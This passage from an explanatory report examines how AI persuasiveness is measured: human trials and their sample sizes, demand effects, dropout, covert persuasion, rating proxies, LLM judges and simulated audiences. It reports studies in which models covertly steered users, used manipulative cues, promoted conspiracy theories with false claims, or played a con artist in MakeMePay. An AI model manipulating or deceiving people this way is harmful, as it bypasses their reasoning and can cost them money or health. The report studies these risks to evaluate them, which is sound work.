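These effects are large by the standards of politics, whichever figure a tester uses. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. They also caution that voters outside a study can ignore a chatbot and hear many competing messages.

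### What makes a model more persuasive

Trials can also show what causes the effect if the tester randomizes features of the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 issues. The newest models were from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparisons are still the most detailed of their kind.

| Change to the persuader | Average gain in points |
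|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant (personalization) | 0.4 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion: open models | 2.3 |
| The same method: models already tuned by their developers | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |

The third and fourth rows cover a kind of post-training, meaning further training or adaptation after a model has learned from its main body of text. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind the most. Training a model only to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

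According to the abstract, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. The average gain from post-training was smaller. Choosing replies in this way added about a third to the effect of the open models (2.3 points on top of 7.3) and about 6% to that of the developers' own models. The 27% is the gain from the best prompting strategy over the basic prompt. Some strategies that psychologists had recommended, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic prompt.

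The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, while the researchers predicted that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2. A tester who reports a score for "GPT-4o" without the version therefore omits a detail that could matter more than the model's size.

To find out why some conditions worked better, the team used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable factual claim in the conversations, which yielded 466,769 claims. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the team counted ratings above 50 as accurate. Professional fact-checkers examined a sample of 198 messages. Their claim counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, so the automated scoring seems good enough for comparing conditions.

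Prompts that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, with each extra claim associated with another 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts it was very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, so a prompt that asks for facts might also persuade by changing the model's tone. Still, the same pattern appeared when they varied post-training, which makes information the most likely explanation.

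The more persuasive conditions were usually less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with the facts-and-evidence prompt and 78% of the time with other prompts. The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective model, prompt and training would raise the persuasive effect from 9.4 points to 15.9 and the share of inaccurate claims from 16% to 30%.

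The false claims may not be what persuades people. When Hackenburg's team told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's 2024 study, the prompt that let the model make things up was the most persuasive overall. Either way, a tester interested in reasoned persuasion should at least report accuracy alongside the persuasiveness score.

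### How many people a comparison needs

A trial can quite easily show that a model persuades people. Showing that it persuades them more than another model takes far larger samples. As in the earlier example of a 2-point difference, suppose that final opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points. With n people per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is 20 × √(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d with a 5% test, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power. Rearranging gives

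n = 2 × 2.8² × 20² / d² ≈ 6,300 / d²

Telling apart two models that differ by 5 points takes about 250 people per model, but a 1-point difference takes about 6,300.

The figure of 20 points is fairly realistic for a trial that adjusts for people's first answers. The standard errors in Lin and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation after this adjustment of about 18 points in Canada and 19 in Poland. In the US it was only about 10.5, which would reduce the number of people needed to detect a 1-point difference to about 1,700 per model. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), opinions had a standard deviation of 25 to 26 points before any conversation. With that much variation, a trial that skipped the first questions would need about 10,000 people per model to detect the same difference.

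Real differences between models are often small. In the *Science* trials, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, by 10.5. Detecting that 1.3-point difference takes about 4,000 people per model. Lin and colleagues compared three families of models in Canada, with 113 to 140 people for each combination of model and candidate. The 95% interval for the difference between Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT ran from −8.5 to 3.7 points. The experiment left little doubt that the chatbots persuaded people, but it couldn't show which was most persuasive.

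This makes it impractical to measure every release precisely. Ranking ten models to within a point, with one prompt per model, would take 63,000 people, not far short of the total in the *Science* study. Testing eight prompts on each model would take half a million.

A tester could settle for a trial with 250 people per version, which would detect a 5-point increase 80% of the time but a 1-point increase only about 9% of the time. Five updates that each added a point could then go unnoticed if the tester compared each version only with the one before. It would be better to compare every new version with the same old one, retested at the same time, so that a gradual rise eventually becomes large enough to detect.

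### Polite participants

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on people's reported opinions were uncorrelated with effects on their actions. People may also misreport their opinions out of politeness towards researchers, which is called a demand effect. Anthropic's test with indisputable facts could not rule this out. Someone who answers the same questions before and after a chatbot argues with them can probably guess the study's purpose. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because people in the control group heard no argument that they could politely accept.

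The simplest safeguard is to hide the study's purpose from participants. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. But Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers' account is better evidence of what they told people, though participants may have worked out the purpose once the AI started praising one candidate.

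Other researchers have told participants the purpose of the study. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected. The treatment effects did not change. Even paying participants to give the expected answers did not consistently produce demand effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. If participants had simply been answering politely, the disclosure should have made the reported effect larger. This result isn't decisive, because the disclosure may also have put people on their guard and reduced real persuasion.

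A tester who is still worried about politeness can estimate how much it could matter. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes creating demand on purpose. In a persuasion trial, the tester could tell some participants that the researchers expect agreement to rise and others that they expect it to fall. If the two groups' answers differ by only a point, politeness is unlikely to explain a 10-point effect. A review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects and that their likely impact is limited.

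Testers can also check whether effects differ among people known to misreport their behavior. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 73% of participants listed studying creators' effects on political attitudes as a possible aim of the study. The researchers checked voting records and found that 28% had falsely reported voting. These people presumably care more than others about giving a good impression, but the treatment effects were nearly the same for them as for everyone else.

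The Massachusetts experiment provides a similar clue. The pro-legalization AI raised strong opponents' support for legalizing psychedelics but had no detectable effect on their views of cannabis, so these opponents were not agreeing with every liberal-sounding statement about drugs. Some could still have reported more support for legalizing psychedelics out of politeness, because that was the subject of the conversation.

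There is less evidence on whether asking the same question twice creates a problem of its own. Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston concluded in 2021 that it mostly doesn't, and recommended asking twice whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

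Demand effects probably account for only a small part of a 10-point result. They are more worrying when two models differ by one point. If people are equally polite to both models, the politeness cancels out, but they might be more polite to a model with a warmer manner. None of the general studies of demand effects tested this.

### Missing participants

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but that can change if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Suppose a pushy chatbot moves 95% of its participants by 10 points and annoys the other 5% so much that they quit. If the opinions of those who quit had moved 20 points the other way, the true average would be 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, but the tester would report 10. That error hardly matters for deciding whether the chatbot persuades at all, but it could reverse the ranking of two chatbots with similar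 scores.

In the *Science* trials, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held. This check is sensible, but it doesn't account for people who left after the conversation pushed them the other way. The voter experiments lost more people, about 10% in Canada and 11% in Poland, though some of them may have left before the conversation. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between the opposing AIs.

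The best safeguard is to ask everyone the final questions, including people who abandon the conversation, so that the tester can compare the groups as originally assigned. The score then has a slightly different meaning, because it measures the effect of being offered the conversation rather than completing it.

### Conversations that people did not choose

The trials described so far paid people to have a persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general assistant and had registered voters in three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for another eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a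 regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

A single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, the single conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 point. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer conversations towards the economy.

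The rarity of persuasive arguments only partly explains the small effect in the covert group. Being in that group raised the share of people who encountered at least one persuasive argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18, five times what Velez and colleagues found. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is a much weaker treatment than a conversation devoted to the subject. Politeness may also have increased the effect measured in the open conversation, since people answered the questions immediately after a chatbot had openly argued with them.

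A regulator therefore can't calculate a chatbot's effect on the public by multiplying the effect from a survey trial by the share of users who talk about politics. Experimenters can fairly reply that both figures are treatment effects, and that Velez and colleagues obtained the second with the same method as the first. But that took twelve weeks and more than 3,000 people for one policy and one set of instructions, and developers will want scores for new models much sooner.

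## The case for ratings and automated scorers, and how well they predict changed minds

Developers release new or updated models every month or so, and trials with thousands of participants can't keep up. In early 2025, OpenAI ran two human tests of persuasion on a nearly finished version of o3-mini, then made small improvements before release. According to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the safety report published with the model, the company treated the results as still valid for the released version. That was probably reasonable, but it shows that the schedule is tight even for a company that can easily afford participants.

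*Can I Influence You?* (Thomas, Masthoff and Oren, 2019) gives reasons besides time why researchers so often rely on ratings. A real test of healthy-eating messages might need food diaries, which are tedious to keep and often unreliable. In a study of travel habits, the weather can outweigh the effect of any message. Some experiments are also unethical, and this problem is worse for AI, since directly testing a model's skill at fraud would mean letting it defraud people. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review of 30 automated methods, recommends them as fast, reproducible and free of such ethical limits.

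Defenders of ratings and automated scorers also argue that a rough measure can show a trend. If a test overstates every model's persuasiveness by the same amount, the error cancels when a tester compares this year's model with last year's. This works only if the error stays the same from one model to the next. If a scorer gives longer answers higher scores, measured persuasiveness will rise when models become wordier, even if they are no more persuasive.

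### How the instruments work

The oldest of these instruments is the questionnaire. Thomas and colleagues collected 60 items from 15 earlier papers, few of which explained how their scales had come about or whether anyone had validated them. Merging and rewording left 30 items, such as "This message is convincing". Participants then rated healthy-eating messages on each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers used factor analysis to find groups of items that rise and fall together. They kept nine items, three for each of three factors:

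- Effectiveness, for example "This message causes me to make some changes in my behavior"
- Quality, for example "This message is accurate"
- Capability, for example "This message has the potential to influence user behavior"

The final scale leaves out "convincing" because that item loaded on more than one factor. That is awkward for the many studies that measure only how convincing people find a message. Thomas and colleagues tested the scale again on messages about email security, but both studies collected ratings, not what people ate or clicked. For the effectiveness items, people forecast their own behaviour. A false claim would lower the quality ratings only if the reader noticed it.

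Another difficulty is that one person's 5 may be another person's 3. Asking people to compare two texts avoids this. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had language models rewrite short texts from news, clickbait, debates and charity appeals to be more or less persuasive. Three annotators saw each original beside its rewrite and chose the one with more persuasive language, with no option to call a tie. They also said whether it was marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive.

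These answers become scores from −3 to 3, which are averaged for each pair. If one annotator finds the rewrite heavily more persuasive, another finds it moderately more persuasive, and a third marginally prefers the original, the pair scores (3 + 2 − 1)/3 ≈ 1.3. An average of zero can reflect disagreement rather than equal persuasiveness, because answers of 3, −1 and −2 also average zero. The annotators' agreement over the 2,697 pairs in the dataset, Persuasive-Pairs, was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

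Pauli and colleagues then trained a small language model to predict the scores, so a tester can now ask a new chatbot to rewrite a set of texts and score the results without recruiting anybody. The score describes a style of writing, and they say they don't measure whether that style persuades people. Their annotators also agreed less about rewrites meant to add persuasive language than about those meant to remove it. This is a drawback when testing for strong persuaders, because the test asks chatbots to make texts more persuasive.

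OpenAI instead compared its models with human writers on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The model replies to a post, and human raters judge the persuasiveness of its reply alongside replies from Reddit users. The score is the probability that raters consider the model's reply more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one, which OpenAI interprets as a percentile. A 2025 news report, *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*, put GPT-3.5 at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. OpenAI set the threshold for "clear superhuman performance" at the 95th percentile and used persuasion tests of this kind to help set its risk ratings.

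The raters in this test are not the people who posted the opinions, so a model can win without changing anyone's mind. A random Reddit reply is also a modest opponent, and beating it says less and less as models improve. Assume that the quality of human replies and of model replies both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that raters judge quality without error. A model whose average reply is d standard deviations better than the average human reply then wins with probability

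P(win) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Improving from d = 0 to d = 1 raises the win rate from 50% to 76%. The same improvement from d = 3 to d = 4 raises it from 98.3% to 99.8%, which a tester could easily miss. OpenAI also had people choose between political messages from different generations of models. That avoids the ceiling, although the result is still a measure of perceived persuasiveness.

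An LLM judge replaces the human raters. Typically, the tester gives the judge a topic and two arguments and asks which is more persuasive, once in each order to cancel any position bias. The tested model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of this kind agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the majority about 65% of the time and with each other 56% of the time. The 65% figure is the fairer benchmark for the judge, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's judgment. The judge did better than that, so it seems a good replacement for one human rater.

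Some tests also simulate the audience, with a language model playing the person to be persuaded. In one test that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, GPT-4.1-mini rates its support for a claim from 1 to 5, discusses the claim with the model under test, and rates it again. The score is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction, so a move from 2 to 4 scores (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) ≈ 0.67. This method copies the design of a human trial at a tiny fraction of the cost, and testers can use it for scenarios they could never try on people. In MakeMePay, an OpenAI game, the model under test plays a con artist and has ten turns to persuade a simulated target to hand over up to $100.

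### Can people tell which message persuades?

Ratings are a useful proxy only if the messages that people rate highly are also the ones that change minds. The classic evidence in their favour is a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitudes over 40 cases, after correcting for unreliability. This figure comes from correlations between individual people's scores, so it shows only that people who think highly of a message tend to hold attitudes closer to the message's position. A tester needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating also has the larger average effect, which this correlation does not establish.

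The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example with three readers per chatbot:

| | Readers' ratings | Same readers' opinion change | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot B | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across the six readers, ratings and opinion change correlate at 0.66. Yet the ratings favour A, and B changes minds more.

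The important test of ratings is whether they identify the more effective of two messages. Daniel O'Keefe's 2018 review examined this in 151 pairs of messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. With 151 pairs the margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could be as high as two in three. If ratings and effects follow a joint normal distribution, 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. A correlation of that size could be somewhat useful to a campaign with hundreds of drafts, but it is very little help in choosing between two.

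In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a study from the Covid-19 pandemic, people rated several short messages as more persuasive than a standard public-health message. The researchers then tested four of them on new participants. All four raised people's intentions to follow health guidelines compared with seeing no message. However, none consistently beat the standard message, so higher ratings did not reliably predict larger effects.

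Conversations with chatbots may have the same problem. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants most often called personal stories persuasive, but stances most often changed after the model encouraged people to consider real organizations or sources. This part of the analysis included only 73 people who had changed their opinions, so it is weak evidence about any one strategy. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes, citing earlier research, that approval of a message and its power to persuade often go together, but raising approval doesn't necessarily change attitudes.

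Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, using 67,215 observations from a randomized survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did "barely better than chance". Members of the public overestimated how persuadable people were, and once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners had been directly involved in developing messages. Neither experience nor expertise on an issue improved predictions.

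The record is mixed. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks on Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners did better than the laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. Forecasters may do better in a field with a few well-studied messages, although seven messages are too few to provide much evidence for this.

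These results limit what an LLM judge can achieve by imitating human raters, because a judge that reproduced their average verdicts perfectly would still pick the more effective message only as often as they do. Reviews can hide this problem by combining different outcomes. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) measured outcomes ranging from attitude change and compliance to perceived effectiveness, and an average across them is hard to interpret as a measure of any one outcome.

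### Anthropic's 2024 comparison

The best-known attempt to replace human participants with models dates from April 2024. Anthropic chose 28 topics on which it expected few people to have firm views, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, and wrote a pair of opposing claims for each. For each claim, three people and five Claude models each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive human author. The study had 3,832 participants. Anthropic scored each argument by the average change in three readers' support for the claim on a 7-point scale.

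Within each of the two model classes, small and large, every new generation was more persuasive than the last. The human arguments scored highest, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, was not statistically significant. Most readers' opinions shifted by one point or not at all.

Anthropic suggested several reasons why models' scores correlated poorly with those from human readers. The models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or understand people too poorly to judge what persuades them.

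The human scores may share some of the blame, because an average of three readers is a noisy target. Suppose a single reader's change of opinion had a reliability of only 0.1 as a measure of the argument. Averaging three readers raises this to

(3 × 0.1) / (1 + 2 × 0.1) = 0.25

and even a perfect predictor would then correlate with the human scores at only √0.25 = 0.5. A poor correlation argument by argument therefore doesn't prove that the models were hopeless judges. The trend across generations is on firmer ground, because each model's score averages over many arguments and readers.

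The persuader and judge models in that study are more than two years old, so it is weak evidence about the judge models of late 2026.

### Newer judges and simulated audiences

Newer judges do only slightly better than chance on a hard version of the task. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, in which one reply had changed the original poster's view and the other had not. Eight models played the poster, read each reply separately, and decided whether it would change their view. They were right between 53.9% and 58.9% of the time, with GPT-5.5 doing best, while random guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5's score is almost exactly the hit rate O'Keefe found for human ratings, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much.

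The test may be a little unfair to the models, because a reply can fail when the poster never read it or had already changed their mind, and no judge could know that from the text. But the models' errors were partly systematic. They favored replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new. The models also agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people, so a panel of models would probably repeat the same mistakes and make them look more certain.

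The wording of the task also affects the results. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) seems to contradict this result. Its LLM judge separated successful ChangeMyView replies from unsuccessful ones well, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure). This is probably because the judge had an easier task. The researchers did not calculate its "effect" score for a second dataset because that dataset lacked people's follow-up reactions, which suggests that the judge had access to the poster's response on ChangeMyView. Recognizing persuasion after it has happened is useful for labelling transcripts, but it doesn't show that the judge can predict persuasion from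 the argument alone.

Simulated audiences have a more mixed record. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) used language models to simulate the participants in experiments on foreign-policy decisions. The simulated results matched the human ones in all three experiments on individuals, and got the direction right in five of six comparisons involving groups. Random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so the group result is encouraging but not conclusive.

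Predicting the direction of the effect is also easy in persuasion research, because nearly every capable model moves people towards the side it argues for. A simulated audience that always shifted slightly towards that side would usually get the direction right. To rank two models, it has to predict which one moves people more, and the foreign-policy result doesn't show that it can.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often get the direction of an effect right but are far less reliable about its size. The paper also cites a study of headline experiments at Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its readers, in which raw outputs from language models recovered only 39% of the real effect. In other work on rewritten headlines, simulated readers overstated the effects,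 so testers can't correct the sizes by multiplying them all by the same number, even for headlines.

The choice of simulated audience can also change which persuader scores highest. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary language model playing the target with a target built around an explicit network of connected beliefs. The ordinary model responded too strongly to a naive persuader, and switching targets changed the ranking of leading models. An LLM judge rated the belief-network target considerably more human-like, which is some evidence in its favour, although the reliability of such judges is also in doubt.

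Dementaviciute and colleagues got steadier results when they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a small Claude model as the audience in two of their tests. The new rankings of the fifteen models correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. The two audience models may well have agreed because they share the same biases, and agreement was easier because the fifteen models ranged from very weak to very strong. In one of those tests, the ranking also correlated at 0.90 with a measure of general capability, more than with any other persuasion test, so a developer would learn little from it that a general capability test couldn't show.

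As of late 2026, LLM judges approximate people's opinions of a text fairly well, but there is little evidence that they or simulated audiences can predict whether a text will change minds. Dementaviciute and colleagues similarly report that human validation shows strong agreement for methods that score arguments and mixed agreement for those that try to measure changes in belief or behaviour.

An automated scorer can do better if it learns directly from whether people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues used a scorer trained this way to choose replies, and it made open models clearly more persuasive, so its predictions were informative. But the gain was much smaller for models already tuned by their developers, which are the ones regulators would most like to score accurately.

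### Groups of models and close contests

People who defend proxies and people who dismiss them often have different tasks in mind. A proxy can be good enough to show that this year's models are more persuasive than those of three years ago, but almost useless for measuring the difference or for ranking the two best models.

As with reliability, much depends on how widely the models being compared differ. Let a model's true effect be T points of opinion change, and suppose the proxy, converted to the same units, gives T plus an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Across a wide range of models, with true effects that have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation between the proxy and the truth is

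√(4² / (4² + 3²)) = 0.8

A developer could publish that figure with some pride. Among the strongest models, whose true effects might have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same proxy with the same error gives

√(1² / (1² + 3²)) ≈ 0.32

If proxy scores and persuasiveness are jointly normal, these correlations mean that the more persuasive of two random models gets the higher proxy score about 80% of the time in the wide group and about 60% of the time among the strongest models.

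Averaging reduces the proxy's error when comparing groups of models. If ten new models are truly 4 points more persuasive than ten old ones, the error in the difference between the group averages is 3 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.3 points, and the proxy will rank the groups correctly more than 99% of the time. For two individual models 1 point apart, the error is 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, and the proxy will rank them correctly about 59% of the time.

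The calculation for groups assumes that errors are independent across models, which is often doubtful. If all ten new models write in a polished style that the judge overrates, they share the same error and averaging doesn't reduce it. The proxy would then show progress in persuasion even if only the style had changed.

Evidence from real tests is consistent with this. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the model rankings from eight reliable automated tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 for the ten models they ran locally, most of them small, and 0.00 for the five frontier models, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. Most of the tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but they differed on which frontier model was most persuasive.

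Testers who validate a proxy for ranking models can't assume that it also works for thresholds, because it may rank the models correctly but get the sizes of their effects wrong. A simulated audience that halves every effect would preserve the ranking, but models with true effects of up to 16 points would pass a regulator's limit of 8. A scorer could also get the average effect right but rank the models incorrectly.

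### Uses that survive

Automated scorers are probably most useful for screening. A team with forty possible prompts can use a judge or simulated audience to choose the five most promising, then test those on people. The foreign-policy researchers similarly propose using simulated participants to decide which treatments are worth a human experiment. Even a weak signal is useful here, because a wrong choice wastes some participants but doesn't put a false score into the final report. Because models undervalue new content, screening may discard unusual approaches that would have worked, so it makes sense to include a few low-scoring prompts in the human trial.

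A developer can also use a proxy to decide when to pay for a trial. If the developer runs the same test on every version, a sudden jump in the score is a good reason to run a trial. If the score doesn't jump, that is weaker evidence that persuasiveness hasn't increased, since the ceiling on win rates or the judge's habits could hide a real increase.

The proxy problem mostly goes away when testers want to know about the text itself. For example, a publisher may want to know whether a model uses persuasive language in summaries that should be neutral. Pauli and colleagues found that giving Meta's Llama 3 a different persona changed how persuasive its language was, even when they asked only for a paraphrase. A scorer trained on human judgements of style is suitable for measuring such language. Testers can also use a judge to count particular features of a conversation, as Google DeepMind does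 with manipulative cues, as long as they present the result only as a count.

Simulated victims remain the only practical option for some dangerous scenarios. A high score on MakeMePay shows that a model will play a con artist and can persuade another model to give it money, but the dollar amount doesn't estimate what people would lose. A low score may mean only that the model refused the role.

A tester who wants more than this needs to calibrate scores against human results. In *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026) treat language models as raters within a measurement model that gives separate estimates for the texts, the prompts that elicited them and the people being assessed, along with indicators of rating quality. Methods like this can detect erratic scoring, but detecting a rater that consistently rewards the wrong qualities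 requires data on changed opinions.

Such data are less scarce than they used to be. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* measured the effects of 720 messages from 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. A tester could score the same messages with a judge and compare its ranking of the models with the measured one. A correlation of 0.6 across the 24 models would have a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.81, much narrower than the interval for ten models. But the messages are single texts from old models, so a judge that passed this test would still need a new one for conversations with current models.

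## The case for scoring encounters instead of models

Trials, ratings and automated judges all give a model a score. Some researchers think the score belongs to an encounter, meaning a particular model talking to a particular person about a particular subject. Two results described earlier support this view. Hackenburg and colleagues' models moved opponents much further than they moved the average participant, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot was far more persuasive in a dedicated conversation than in everyday use. If changing the listener or the setting alters the result this much, a score for the model alone may not describe anything stable. Yet Weidinger and colleagues report that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI accounted for how people interact with it.

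A treatment effect also doesn't show how the model produced it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, but an automated fact-checker rated 26.5% of the claims for the theories as false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against them. A tester who saw only the effects couldn't have told which one relied more on misleading people.

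Standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against them. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Changing the prompt separated the two effects, which asking the participants wouldn't have done, since they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger.

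### Process harm and outcome harm

A tester has to distinguish manipulation from other persuasion before scoring it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and Google, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing someone's beliefs or behaviour. Its definition of rational persuasion resembles that of reasoned persuasion given earlier, but also requires the goal to be open. It defines manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or impairs the listener's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

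On this definition, manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person. If a chatbot invents a health scare to sell a supplement, a user who ignores it suffers process harm, while one who spends the rent money on the supplement suffers both.

Each kind of harm has its own measure. Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often the model uses manipulative cues:

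propensity = responses with at least one cue / all responses

Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how much an interaction changes what people believe or do, compared with a control condition. It is a loose proxy because it includes changes that harm nobody, such as moving imaginary savings into a safer fund, and changes produced by honest arguments. Like the effects in the conspiracy experiments, it can't separate honest from misleading persuasion. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names such ethical concerns as an obstacle to realistic tests of manipulation.

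*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation differently, as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from them. A chatbot that secretly promotes one product with true and relevant facts is manipulative by this definition, but it could score zero on a count of cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. An openly partisan chatbot that exaggerates every danger would score high on that count without being manipulative by the definition. In the DeepMind study, the model had a covert goal in every conversation with participants, so all of those conversations were manipulative in this sense.

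### The DeepMind study

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They tested a single model, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants placed their initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to each of three conditions:

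- Explicit steering: the model had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Information cards: participants turned over cards that favoured one side, without talking to an AI.

After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the cards, participants gave their view again. They then faced two choices they believed were real.

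| Domain | Task | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to consult a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen split |
| Health | Choose between a stronger supplement and one with fewer side effects | Ask to consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

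The study measures changes in belief in two ways. People who began on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as "flipped" if they ended up on the other side of 50. Everyone else counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. These thresholds discard information, because an opponent who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a success but one who moves from 5 to 45 doesn't.

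| Share whose belief changed as intended | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
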